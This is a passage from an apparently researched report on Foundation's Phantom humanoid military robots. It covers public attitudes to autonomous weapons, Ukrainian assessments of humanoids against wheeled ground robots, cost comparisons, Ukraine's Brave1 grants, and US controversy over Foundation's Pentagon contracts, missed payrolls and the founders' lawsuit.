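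Reliability also matters a great deal. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an American experiment, found that attitudes depended on how error-prone people believed the weapons to be, and found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made a difference. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

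This is compatible with the 2020 Ipsos survey, in which 66% of opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill because it would "cross a moral line" and only 42% mentioned technical failures, since people can hold a moral objection and also worry about accidents. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of people's attitudes depends partly on moral conviction and partly on whether they object to the weapon itself or to its results. A successful safety test might therefore reassure people who fear accidents, but not those who share Asaro's objection.

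### Whether killer-robot films make a difference

In 2018 Carpenter and Kevin Young published an experiment that directly tested the influence of films on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and they explained it in Good Authority. They asked people which hit science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons, to remind them of the films, and half answered them afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

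Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had earlier found that the label also made no difference to support for a campaign to ban the weapons. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, and more so if they answered the film questions first. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words.

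This is decent evidence that campaigners did not create the opposition by talking about killer robots. It is weaker evidence about the July headlines, because a list of film titles is a weaker reminder than a photograph of a black humanoid holding a gun. The experiment also couldn't measure an influence that nearly everyone shares. If decades of *Terminator* films had made the whole country warier, both halves of the sample would have been equally wary. And because people chose what to watch, the heavy viewers may have differed from the others in other ways.

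Films can also make robots more acceptable. In an older experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues, people who watched a film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer idea of humanoids afterward, which was indirectly linked to greater acceptance.

### Whether a human shape makes a difference

No experiment seems to compare reactions to an armed humanoid with reactions to a wheeled robot carrying the same gun, though a few studies come close.

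Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, had 282 people read about an armed humanoid in a raid on a compound, much like the mission Pathak has in mind. An officer orders an operator to send the robot in, it fires its machine gun in unclear circumstances, and a girl later dies. Some participants read that the robot was sophisticated, and others that it was less so. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants blamed the sophisticated robot more (3.53 against 2.95), but they blamed the officer and the operator much more than either robot, at around 5 in both versions. Docherty's worry that nobody may be criminally responsible is a legal one, and these participants readily blamed the humans involved.

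Every participant in that study read about a humanoid, so it cannot show whether the shape mattered. In two other experiments by Dawtry and Callan, participants blamed a machine about a third of a point more when it was called an "autonomous robot". The press's loose use of "autonomous" for the Phantoms may have had a similar effect on readers. PLOS's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) similarly reports that people gave more blame to AI systems that seemed to have human-like minds.

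In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemies from civilians with a robot's advice. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference to participants' trust, but they trusted the most human-like of several virtual robots modestly more than the least human-like. This finding lends a little support to van Rooijen's fear that people will trust human-shaped machines too easily, though the study tested advice from a friendly robot, which is very different from meeting a faceless one in the street.

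### What follows for the Phantoms

Most people probably have no settled view of Foundation's Phantom robots. In the Morning Consult poll, 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute, which was a much bigger story. Answers to a poll about the Phantom would depend heavily on how the question described it.

The two unarmed robots would probably not alarm many people if they were described accurately. Respondents in all nine countries of the January survey were more comfortable with non-lethal uses of military AI than with lethal ones, although none of the six examples was a robot carrying supplies.

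An armed Phantom would be more divisive, and public reaction would depend heavily on the operator. Foundation's promise that a person approves each shot matches what large majorities of Americans want. Reaction to Pathak's proposed exceptions is harder to judge, because the polls did not ask separately about shooting down rockets or about a robot with less than a minute to act. The public would probably accept the exception for rockets much more easily than the other.

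Foundation's public arguments are well chosen, since protecting soldiers and keeping up with rivals both raise support in surveys. But news of a robot falling over could lower support. Outside an experiment, people hear both the arguments and the bad news, and nobody has measured which affects support more.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. That worry is closer to what the critics told TIME than to fear of a machine uprising like the one in *The Terminator*.

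The largest gap in the surveys is opinion in Ukraine. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Ukrainians, who have far more experience of military robots than the people surveyed. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were somewhat more supportive of military AI. The difference between those who trusted Russia most and least was small, at most about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. Ukrainians might well be even more supportive, but it is a guess whether they would support humanoids, which have to compete there with drones and ground robots that people already know.

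## Whether a human-shaped robot is useful at the front, March to July 2026

Ukrainian soldiers and officials have said a lot about military robots but hardly anything about the Phantom. The robots they know are mostly low vehicles on wheels or tracks, which are cheap, carry a lot and are easy to replace. No humanoid yet has those advantages. The Phantom's supporters argue that it could go where wheeled vehicles can't, such as up a staircase or down into a bunker, and use tools and weapons designed for human hands.

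### How Ukrainian media judged the Phantoms

UNITED24 Media ran the most enthusiastic headline in March, but its article also listed many risks. The outlet's parent organisation also raises money for ordinary ground robots. According to an earlier UNITED24 Media appeal, donors had already paid for 619 of them, which made the two borrowed humanoids a novelty by comparison.

Other outlets were less enthusiastic. Ukrinform, the state news agency, reported the trial and the plan to send better robots without judging either. RazomUA's *Phantom MK-1 for the front* describes the Phantoms as "more of a supplement to the arsenal" and lists as open questions how troops would recharge and repair them and protect their radio links.

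The harshest verdict came after Pathak's CNBC interview, in Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*. The article draws on CNBC, although its headline suggests that Ukrainian testers had found the robot wanting. The faults it lists, such as the small load and the lack of waterproofing, were design features that Foundation knew about before the robots left San Francisco, so "limited suitability" is a reasonable reading of the specifications rather than the result of a Ukrainian test. Neither Militarnyi nor RazomUA quotes a Ukrainian soldier who had worked with a Phantom, and there may be none, since Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology cluster, later confirmed to Focal News that no demonstrations had taken place.

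### The robots Ukraine already has

Ukraine had almost no makers of ground combat robots before the full-scale invasion. By April 2026 it had more than 280, according to Khomenko's *Ukraine Moves to Replace Frontline Soldiers With 25,000 Ground Robots*. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said on 18 April that the ministry planned to contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, twice as many as it had bought in all of 2025. The ministry had already signed contracts worth 11 billion hryvnias (roughly $260 million). Fedorov wanted robots to eventually do all front-line logistics.

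Ground robots carried out about 21,500 missions in the first quarter of 2026, more than 9,000 of them in March. Rzeczpospolita reported a total of 66,000 for the first half of the year. If both counts cover the same kinds of mission, the second quarter had about 44,500, more than double the first.

This success came after a slump. Serhii Beskrestnov, a military radio specialist known as "Flash" who advised Fedorov, described it in dev.ua's *We want robots to take the first blow*. Manufacturers had neglected spare parts and repair teams, and soldiers had little training, so crews abandoned robots over minor faults. Many manufacturers stopped work, and the army disbanded some specialised units. Interest recovered after a few units, including the Third Assault Brigade, set up their own operator schools and showed that robots could supply the most dangerous positions.

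If troops gave up on fairly simple wheeled vehicles because nobody could fix them, humanoids, which have many more moving parts, would need an even better repair service. Foundation, a San Francisco company with two robots in Ukraine, could hardly provide one.

Ground robot designs are still changing quickly, however. Mezha's *Military robots have gone through hundreds of changes* reports that even the military cannot say what the ideal ground robot looks like, and that makers work it out by constantly talking with soldiers. That leaves some room for a humanoid, if it can do a job soldiers need done.

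### What soldiers and commanders say

Commanders value ground robots mainly for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. Colonel Anatolii Kulykivskyi of the 3rd Assault Brigade said ground robots handled 70% of his brigade's front-line logistics, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units could manage with fewer infantry if they used ground robots well.

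Few of them expect robots to replace soldiers completely. Kyrylo Veres, commander of the 20th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told UNITED24 Media that "these systems won't replace soldiers but can significantly reduce losses." *Are Robots Replacing Soldiers in Ukraine War?* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports the same view among troops and contrasts it with foreign reports of machines replacing soldiers. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, thinks ground robots would struggle to hold territory. In RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, he compares them to tanks without infantry support.

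In Online.UA's *Robots won't replace people completely in Russia's war against Ukraine*, Oleksandr Yabchanka, a company commander in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, says robots won't replace people soon, partly because the front needs hands. That reason seems to favour humanoids, since the Phantom is supposed to offer hands. But the BBC found in June that the MK-1's hands lacked strength and dexterity and that it had no proper wrists, so it could not have met this need.

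Serhii Volkov, who leads a ground robot company in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, expects development to go in a different direction, toward robotic tanks (ArmyInform, *Robotic tanks may appear in the near future*, 2025). He recalled that the first ground robots sometimes frightened Ukrainian soldiers, who thought Russians had got behind their lines. A humanoid walking up to a trench at dusk would make that mistake much more likely, and the soldiers might shoot it.

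### Russian reactions

Russian officials seem to have said nothing in public about the two Phantoms. RT and SecurityLab published their coverage only in November, after Foundation's later publicity.

Ukraine's wheeled and tracked robots got more attention than the humanoids. In April, Russia's defence ministry reported that Ukrainian forces had begun using ground robots to attack as well as defend, according to 15min's *Rusijos propagandininkai nustėro*. The Lithuanian report's headline calls Russian propagandists stunned, which may be partly wishful. Still, the ministry had more reason to comment on robots that attacked its troops than on two unarmed humanoids in an undisclosed place.

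Tollast expects robots from the two sides to fight each other before long, calling it "a matter of time" in RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026). LeBlanc imagines humanoids fighting these battles, but judging by what Ukraine is buying, the first would probably be between small vehicles.

### The case for legs and hands

Foundation's argument that a humanoid can use buildings, tools and weapons made for people has some merit at the front. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* lists stairs and narrow corridors among the places where a human shape would help.

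Pathak also thinks legs have become easier to build than wheels. In a September 2025 post, which UNITED24 Media embedded in its March article, he wrote that Foundation was switching to reinforcement learning, in which software learns to walk by trial and error, and that this had made the software much simpler. Less than six months later, the TIME reporter watched a Phantom fall over. Pathak may be right about the software, but the legs still need just as many motors, and walking still uses power.

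The case for a human-shaped robot is stronger for climbing stairs than for firing weapons. The only entrance to a basement in a ruined town may be a staircase, where a wheeled robot may be useless. Bolting a gun to a vehicle and firing it remotely, as Ukrainian units already do, is usually simpler than building a hand that can hold a rifle. A hand would be more useful for varied work, such as opening a door, moving rubble off a box and then picking the box up.

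Four-legged robots further weaken the case for humanoids because they can climb stairs and cross rubble without balancing on two feet. Dean Fankhauser, who runs the humanoid robotics advisory firm Robozaps, told the BBC in the article that Hiru News reprinted that four-legged robots can cross terrain faster and more efficiently than humanoids. The humanoid's advantage is therefore that it can combine climbing with reaching and handling objects in spaces built for people. That could matter in city fighting, but such work is only a small part of what ground robots now do in Ukraine.

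### The case against

A fault in any of the Phantom's 20 or so motors can disable it, and even static electricity made it collapse, according to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista. Unlike a wheeled robot, a humanoid falls when it loses power and may damage itself. On a battlefield it would have to cross mud, shell craters and debris instead of a flat factory floor. Euromaidan Press points out that soldiers would also have to repair it in the field.

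Beskrestnov warned in May that ground robots have a harder time keeping a radio link than aerial drones, because terrain, buildings and lines of trees keep interfering with the signal. Russian jamming makes this worse. The Phantom balances with its own software and wouldn't fall simply because an operator lost contact, so Euromaidan Press overstates the problem when it argues that it would "apply doubly" to a robot trying to keep its balance. The Phantom would still use its battery to stand while it waited.

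Foundation's software might make the Phantom less vulnerable to jamming, because the robot could finish a delivery after losing its signal. The BBC reported that an operator can give the Phantom a goal, such as moving supplies, and the robot then finds its way using cameras. But navigating this way doesn't require legs, so an army could put similar software in a wheeled vehicle.

#### Fankhauser and Griffin

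Fankhauser's firm also runs a marketplace for commercial robots, so he has no obvious reason to understate what humanoids can do. He told the BBC it was "completely inevitable" that some company would try to arm them, but he thought today's commercial models could barely handle warehouse packing, "let alone open a door". He called it "fanciful" to think China could fight effectively with humanoids if a war over Taiwan began today, because China's impressive displays took place in controlled settings. He added that things might be different in five or ten years.

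Robert Griffin works on humanoids at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a non-profit whose projects include military-funded research on non-combat uses. Foundation bought one of the institute's spin-out companies to get part of its core technology. Griffin thinks humanoids could reduce the risk to soldiers.

He mainly doubts that the robots can handle surprises. He gave the example of a robot that jumps through a window of unknown height, lands on uneven ground and has to find its way through an unfamiliar room. He said people who see a human shape assume human ability, but these systems "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet." Soldiers have fooled AI systems by turning somersaults or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. This matters for Pathak's favourite mission, raiding a building, because the people inside would be trying to do something unexpected.

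Fankhauser and Griffin were judging the technology as it stood in June, and AI is improving fast. Better software could address many of Griffin's concerns about unfamiliar rooms. Batteries and joints are likely to improve more slowly. Griffin said short running time was "plaguing every humanoid company" and that the six hours Foundation promises for the MK-2 would be "very impressive".

### One month of supplies, on wheels and on foot

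The Lowy Institute reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade moved more than 200 tonnes of goods with ground robots in one month, which it compares to 10,000 soldiers each carrying 20 kg. The MK-1's limit is also 20 kg, so Phantoms would have needed 10,000 trips to do the same work.

One Ukrainian soldier said his unit's Termit, a Ukrainian ground robot, made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours per trip.

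The Phantom costs about $150,000, according to Militarnyi. Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian forces had received 1,028 ground robots through a defence ministry marketplace by mid-2026, for $11.7 million. That is about $11,400 each. Loads vary by model, but 100 kg is a cautious guess for what a supply robot can carry, since many of these robots evacuate wounded adults.

| | Load per trip | Trips for 200 tonnes | Robots needed | Cost of the robots |
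|---|---|---|---|---|
| MK-1 | 20 kg | 10,000 | 556 | $83 million |
| MK-2, if it costs the same as the MK-1 | 91 kg | about 2,200 | 123 | $18 million |
| MK-2, at $20,000 each | 91 kg | about 2,200 | 123 | $2.5 million |
| Ground robot with an assumed 100 kg load | 100 kg | 2,000 | 112 | $1.3 million |

At these prices, a ground robot would be a better buy than the MK-1 even if it carried only 2 kg, so the result hardly depends on the guess about loads. The third row uses Foundation's long-term goal of making each robot for less than $20,000 and leaves out profit. If the company reaches that goal, the gap becomes small enough for a humanoid's other abilities to matter.

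The calculation favors the Phantoms by assuming that they complete the trip as quickly as the Termit. On flat ground, a robot walking at nearly 4 miles an hour could cover about 30 km in five hours, so speed would not be the obstacle. Running time is a bigger problem, because even the MK-2's planned six hours would leave only an hour to spare on a five-hour trip. Losses would also be far more expensive, since one Phantom costs as much as about 13 ground robots.

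Wheeled robots do best on long supply runs, so this comparison can't show whether a humanoid would be useful inside a building. A humanoid could, for instance, take over from a wheeled robot at the top of the basement stairs. But most supplies go to positions where soldiers can carry the boxes the last few metres themselves.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, raised the same problem in comments to CNBC. According to Vasylchuk, Sisson thinks the war has shown the importance of producing technology quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, while humanoids are complex and expensive. Foundation evidently accepts the need for large numbers, since it wants to make at least 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, but that target doesn't make its current robots any cheaper.

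### The Brave1 competition

In May, Beskrestnov said that Ukraine's defence industry deliberately avoided spending resources on humanoids. At the start of July, the ministry he advised announced a grant competition to develop them.

Fedorov presented the competition as a way to hold the front with fewer soldiers exposed to drones. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, gave the more strategic reason that humanoids were developing quickly in China and the United States and could help the Ukrainian army (Censor.NET, *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots to help Armed Forces*).

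The grants are only for Ukrainian developers and military uses. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania lanza un programa para desarrollar robots humanoides que puedan ayudar* (2026) lists the tasks officials have in mind: carrying ammunition and supplies, evacuating the wounded, reconnaissance and work in especially dangerous areas. The organisers admitted that the technology was at an early stage. They expected the first robots to be simple and to test particular abilities, with more complex models to follow. Brave1 had developed aerial drones and ground robots in a similar way, by getting early versions to soldiers and improving them quickly.

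#### How much money?

Amir correctly reported that the programme offered more than 100 million hryvnias for "breakthrough projects". That money covers five priority areas: humanoids, aerial buggies, defences against glide bombs, laser air defence and Ukrainian-made radars, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new grant list reads like map of war* puts the total at just over $2.4 million.

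The ministry did not say how much would go to humanoids. An equal share would be about $480,000, enough to buy three Phantoms or 42 ordinary ground robots. The ministry wrote that Brave1 would announce these competitions "soon", so headlines describing the humanoid grants as already open may have been premature. Brave1's regular grants range from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias per project, depending on how mature the technology is, but the ministry did not say whether those limits would apply to humanoids.

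The new fund is small compared with other defence spending. Humanoids and four other technologies have to share the same amount that an earlier Brave1 competition offered for AI alone, as described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Up to UAH 100 million for breakthrough AI solutions*. The state put 620 million hryvnias into explosives production, according to the ministry's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*. The ground robot contracts signed by April were worth about 100 times the new fund.

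Ukraine is therefore using small grants to find out whether humanoids could become useful, and to have a few engineers who understand them if they do, while it spends far more on wheeled and tracked robots. This is a sensible way to treat an unproven technology. It is also compatible with Beskrestnov's remark in May, because the state can pay for a few prototypes without asking manufacturers to change what they produce.

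Fedorov seems to have more faith in the idea. In September, after leaving the ministry, he called for humanoids that would take over soldiers' tasks, according to *Vil sende robothær mot Russland* (Johnsen, 2026). Those robots would do far more than the simple first models that Brave1 expects.

#### "Wheels still win"

Euromaidan Press wrote in its headline about the announcement that "wheels still win", and Amir's TechRadar article used almost the same phrase in mid-July. Both relied on Ukraine's own record. The defence ministry had approved 67 new ground robot models for military use in the first half of 2026, and none had two legs.

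This is good evidence of what works now, but weaker evidence of what might work later. Hardly anyone in Ukraine had tried to build a military humanoid, so its absence from the list is unsurprising. Commanders also chose the many thousands of successful missions because their robots could do them. Nobody counts the jobs in stairwells and basements that they gave to soldiers because no robot could do them.

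#### Did the Phantoms prompt the grants?

Euromaidan Press links the grant most directly to the Phantom MK-1, which it describes as the only humanoid tested in real combat conditions in Ukraine. It lists the robot's limitations and writes that the grant "reflects those limitations" by letting developers start with simpler robots. But it doesn't quote any official who said so, and Brave1 had already used a step-by-step approach for other weapons.

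Reports by Censor.NET, dev.ua and Gwara Media mention the Phantoms only as background. Gwara Media adds that such robots are heavy, expensive and prone to losing their balance, but does not claim that this influenced the programme. Hrytseniuk spoke generally about progress in China and the United States. Foundation's publicity may have helped put humanoids on the agenda, but the programme is unlikely to have resulted from lessons learned in a trial if, as Brave1 later confirmed, no demonstrations took place.

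## Political and financial scrutiny in the United States, April to December 2026

In April 2026, Pathak and Eric Trump discussed battlefield robots and competition with China on the Fox Business programme *Mornings with Maria*. Focal News later reported that the host, Maria Bartiromo, told viewers Foundation had won $24 million in Pentagon work. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, called the company's contracts "corruption in plain sight", according to The Next Web. After that, American reporters paid more attention to Foundation's backers and contracts, and by November they were writing mostly about whether it could pay its staff.

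### Eric Trump and the corruption charge

Eric Trump, who helps run the Trump family's business, is both an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. Speaking about China on Fox, he said, "We have to win robotics." Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* was just as supportive. It described robots designed to breach enemy sites and "spare American lives", and repeated Pathak's claim that the next Phantom would be the strongest humanoid in the world.

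Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected disgusted reactions to the same broadcast. One critic called the US government one of the most corrupt on earth, a comment on the whole administration more than on this contract.

Warren's objection is easier to assess. Departments that answer to the president are buying from a company in which his son has a stake, and officials may favour it without being asked. This is a conflict of interest even if Foundation won every contract fairly. Corruption in the stricter sense would require someone to have steered a contract to the company, and the public case so far rests only on the family connection.

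The connection soon featured in headlines about the Ukraine trial too. At the end of May, The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* reported that Foundation wanted the robots on American front lines within 18 months. In Ukraine, Svitlana Kravchenko covered Pathak's CNBC interview for the news site Babel under a headline about a "startup linked to Trump's son". Her article described robots fetching and delivering cargo, and Eric Trump had no reported part in that work.

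### What the Pentagon contracts are worth

Reports have valued Foundation's military contracts at about $10 million, $18 million and $24 million. The lowest figure may be an earlier or partial count. The other two changed as people repeated them. A search of federal records found a much smaller figure.

| Date (2026) | Source | Amount | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | eWeek, citing NBC Bay Area | At least $18 million | Contracts with the Army, Air Force and Navy |
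| 13 March | *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* | About $24 million | Research contracts with the same three services |
| 3 April | Semafor | $24 million | One deal, "recently inked" |
| April | Fox Business | $24 million | One contract, recently secured |
| 14 November | Focal News | $3.22 million | Four contracts held by a subsidiary |

The $24 million had already been reported in mid-March as the combined value of several research contracts. Three weeks later, Bartiromo announced it as a single new deal.

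Focal News reported that federal spending records show no $24 million contract awarded to Foundation. The four smaller contracts belong to Boardwalk Robotics, which Foundation bought. Boardwalk's research partner, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where Robert Griffin works, secured an award of about $24 million roughly a year before the Fox broadcast. That award probably accounts for all or most of the $24 million figure. However, the Focal News article is unsigned, and NBC Bay Area, which also used federal data, reported $18 million.

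Both counts could be accurate. Federal records list both the money the government has already committed and the larger sum a contract could reach if the government exercises every option. A company can also earn money as a subcontractor on someone else's award, which a search for its own name may miss.

Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*, attributes the whole $24 million to the purchase of Boardwalk, which he dates to 2024. If he is right, Foundation acquired its Pentagon business through that purchase, before Donald Trump returned to office. That would be a good answer to Warren about the existing contracts, but not about future ones, which Eric Trump could still help to win.

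It would also undermine the account given on Fox. Foundation can't reasonably present the $24 million both as a new victory in the race with China and as old research money that came with a subsidiary and had nothing to do with the president's son.

eWeek listed research, logistics and equipment manufacturing as uses of the money. The Next Web described tests of humanoids for breaching enemy positions, which sounds much more aggressive. It may have been referring to the trials planned with the US Marine Corps, in which a Phantom would learn to place explosives on doors. The Pentagon is paying to find out what humanoids can do, and none of these descriptions amounts to an order for a robot army.

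Foundation's robots can't do much yet. During a visit in July, an MK-1 failed to finish loading mortar shells in 15 minutes, Focal News reported, although Foundation had released a video of that task in May. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, said the technology was "a decade or even more" behind what the market expects. Scott Patterson, a Marine veteran who runs a laundry robotics startup, watched the mortar video and said "You just make an auto turret", wondering why anyone would use a humanoid for the job.

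Patterson's objection is more damaging than Loianno's. More research could close the gap Loianno describes, but it wouldn't make a humanoid the sensible way to load a mortar.

### Robots for the border

Foundation also hoped to sell robots to the Department of Homeland Security. In March LeBlanc said the company was in "very close contact" with the department about patrols on the southern border.

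In August, Pathak told Fox News Digital that Foundation had already demonstrated its technology to DHS officials and was "starting to negotiate contracts" with national security agencies. *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026), a repost of the Fox article, describes how a Phantom would walk through terrain that is difficult for people, vehicles and aerial drones, look for anyone crossing the border, and alert federal agents.

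The department told Fox that it had no "non-contractual agreements, pilots, or active prime contracts with Foundation". This doesn't contradict Pathak, since a company can hold talks and give a demonstration without signing anything, and having no prime contracts doesn't rule out work as a subcontractor. But the department still had not begun a pilot five months after LeBlanc spoke of very close contact.

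Fox's coverage of Foundation was mostly friendly, but in this case its reporter checked with the supposed customer and published the answer. A similar call to the Pentagon in April might have resolved the questions about the $24 million.

### Thousands of robots promised, fewer than 200 built

In autumn 2025 Foundation told NewsNation that it aimed to produce 10,000 robots in 2026. The founders also told NBC Bay Area that they expected to be making 10,000 to 20,000 a year by the end of 2026. Later, while Foundation was seeking $500 million from investors at a valuation of more than $3 billion, The Next Web reported a target of 50,000 by 2027.

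A company source has since told NBC Bay Area that Foundation built fewer than 200 robots in 2026, less than 2% of even the lower target, according to Maxwell (2026), in *SF Robotics Startup Founders Sue Each Other Over Millions*. The true number may be far lower. Tangermann counted only about ten robots rolled out by September, though he may have left out machines that never went to a customer.

Court papers suggest that the company's plans were always more modest. In 2025, the year of those predictions, Foundation ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, to build 100 robots. Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026) gives these figures and reports that the founders more recently planned to make 5,000 robots in 2027, a tenth of the number given in The Next Web.

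If Baro's parts were for all 100 robots, they cost about $22,000 per robot. That is more than the $20,000 Foundation eventually wants to spend on making a complete robot. Larger orders and the MK-2's simpler design should lower the price, but Foundation is still far from its goal.

Startups often miss their targets and investors usually discount them, but Foundation's targets mattered more than most because its founders' argument about deterrence requires a very large number of robots. At 200 a year, building even 100,000 would take 500 years.

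### Why reporters brought up Synapse

When Pathak's previous company, Synapse, went bankrupt in 2024, many customers of the financial apps it connected to banks lost access to their money. Reporters covering Foundation mentioned this well before it ran short of cash. In April, Semafor wrote that Pathak had "something to prove", and The Next Web put "a bankrupt fintech CEO" in a headline, which was a little unfair, since it was Synapse that went bankrupt.

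Synapse's failure is relevant to anyone deciding whether to rely on Foundation, though it doesn't prove fraud or incompetence, and many founders succeed after a failed business. Customers of the apps had trusted Synapse, which most of them had never heard of, to keep proper track of their money. Foundation asks investors and the Pentagon for similar trust, and in August its employees began to learn how well it managed its cash.

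### From late pay to lost health cover

Foundation dismissed its chief robotics engineer, Brandon Shrewsbury, in December 2025, six weeks before his first stock options were due to vest. In February, when the company says it sent robots to Ukraine, its then head of people apologised to him by text for a delayed payment that was waiting for Pathak's approval. In July, Shrewsbury asked a San Francisco court to send his claim for $100,000 in severance and expenses to arbitration, Focal News reported.

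In August, Foundation didn't have enough cash to make payroll. It paid its staff roughly two days late, after one of its investors lent it money to cover the gap, according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026). Baro Studio sued Foundation the same month, claiming $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs.

Foundation paid its staff on 15 October but could not pay them on the next payday, 30 October, and they were still waiting two weeks later. CNBC broke the story on 14 November, the same day that RT en Español published LeBlanc's confident remarks to Fox News about the Ukraine "test".

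CNBC also reported that Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from the company, money that people familiar with the matter said he used to buy a home. Investors were already worried about how Foundation was run, according to Tech Times UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Soldier Startup Misses Payroll* (2026), and the company was asking them for more money at the time.

Sources disagree about when Pathak took the loan. Economy Media, following CNBC's first report, dates it to 2024. Focal News, citing court documents, dates it to August 2025, when Pathak was the sole board member and authorised the loan himself. The August 2025 date is better supported, and CNBC's December report also puts the loan in 2025. The later date makes the loan look worse, because it leaves only about a year between the house purchase and the first late payroll.

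On the evening of Friday 20 November, Foundation's employees learned from a memo that their health insurance had ended, retroactively to October. Anyone who had seen a doctor since then might have to pay the bill. Faisal (2026) summarised CNBC's account of the memo in *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits*. Foundation offered to reimburse the premiums if employees paid to continue their cover for November, and said it was arranging a new provider. It blamed Rippling, which administered its pay and benefits. Rippling disagreed, and pointed to what happens when clients can't meet their payroll and benefits obligations.

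Rippling's account is easier to believe because Foundation had by then missed two paydays. Even so, Foundation presented the MK-2 within days of the memo. A company that urgently needs investors has good reason to show them its best product, though the timing may look brazen.

Foundation was looking for emergency financing, possibly $150 million from Base Group. According to LeBlanc's later lawsuit, the company owes vendors and creditors roughly $7 million.

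### The founders turn on each other

Pathak dismissed LeBlanc on 25 November, accusing him of embezzlement, misappropriation and fraud, which LeBlanc denies. On 2 December, LeBlanc sued Foundation and Pathak in Los Angeles County Superior Court for wrongful termination, defamation and unpaid wages. Faisal (2026) notes in *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* that no court has ruled on either side's claims, but he writes in his headline that the chief executive fired LeBlanc "over" the loan, which is LeBlanc's version of events.

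LeBlanc alleges that he raised the missed payroll and the house purchase with the board and asked the company's lawyer for the loan documents, and that Pathak dismissed him in retaliation. In the complaint, he calls Pathak a "serial fraudster" and alleges that Pathak "treats Foundation's money as his own". He also argues that Pathak had no power to dismiss him, because a dismissal required a unanimous vote of the board, including LeBlanc's own.

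Foundation's lawyers say the dismissal was justified. They accuse LeBlanc of using the company's money and employees to promote himself, his new book and a competing robotics company he founded. They cite more than $63,000 in charges over 16 days, including about $12,000 in airfare and a $12,384 Airbnb stay. They also allege that he gave no itemised receipts or business reason for $1.4 million in charges. Maxwell's article describes only LeBlanc's suit and these counter-allegations, although its headline says the founders are suing each other.

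Pathak reportedly told his staff that the loan had nothing to do with the company's current difficulties, and that he had put his own money into Foundation while drawing only a nominal salary. The company's lawyers say the loan was legal and that investors knew about it.

He may be right that the loan didn't cause the crisis. Foundation had about 80 employees in November. If each cost $15,000 a month, which is only a guess, $4.6 million would have paid them all for nearly four months. A company spending heavily on hardware could still have run out of money a little later. But the $4.6 million would have covered every payroll it missed, so employees had good reason to ask why Pathak didn't repay the loan in October.

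The founders also disagree about whether Foundation disclosed the loan to investors. LeBlanc says it neither told them about the loan nor mentioned it when describing its debts during fundraising. The lawyers say it did disclose the loan. Documents held by the investment firms should be able to settle this. If they mention the loan, LeBlanc's case about concealment is much weaker, though Pathak would still have approved a loan to himself as the only board member.

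Both accusations could also be true, which would mean that two founders each spent large sums with little oversight and that staff suffered as a result. The company's next move suggests that it saw a need for more oversight. In a press release on 7 December, Foundation Future Industries announced two new directors. One is Dmitriy Chebotarev of Vosht Capital, whom it described as its largest investor. The other, Richie Mathews, will oversee finance, draw up a financial plan for 2027 and lead the search for a permanent chief financial officer, which the company lacked even as it sought $500 million.

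A spokesperson confirmed that three payrolls had been late, said the company had since paid two of them, and promised that all employees would eventually receive the rest.

### The Ukraine trial in the new coverage

Reporters covering the payroll and the lawsuit now mentioned Ukraine only as background, and their accounts of it differed widely. On 17 November Wilkins credited Foundation with "what is likely the first deployment" of humanoids to a combat theatre. He wrote that the robots had been on the front lines and had "reportedly" done reconnaissance there. Three days earlier, Focal News had reported that the team never crossed the border. Wilkins had covered the story since March and seems to have reused his earlier description.

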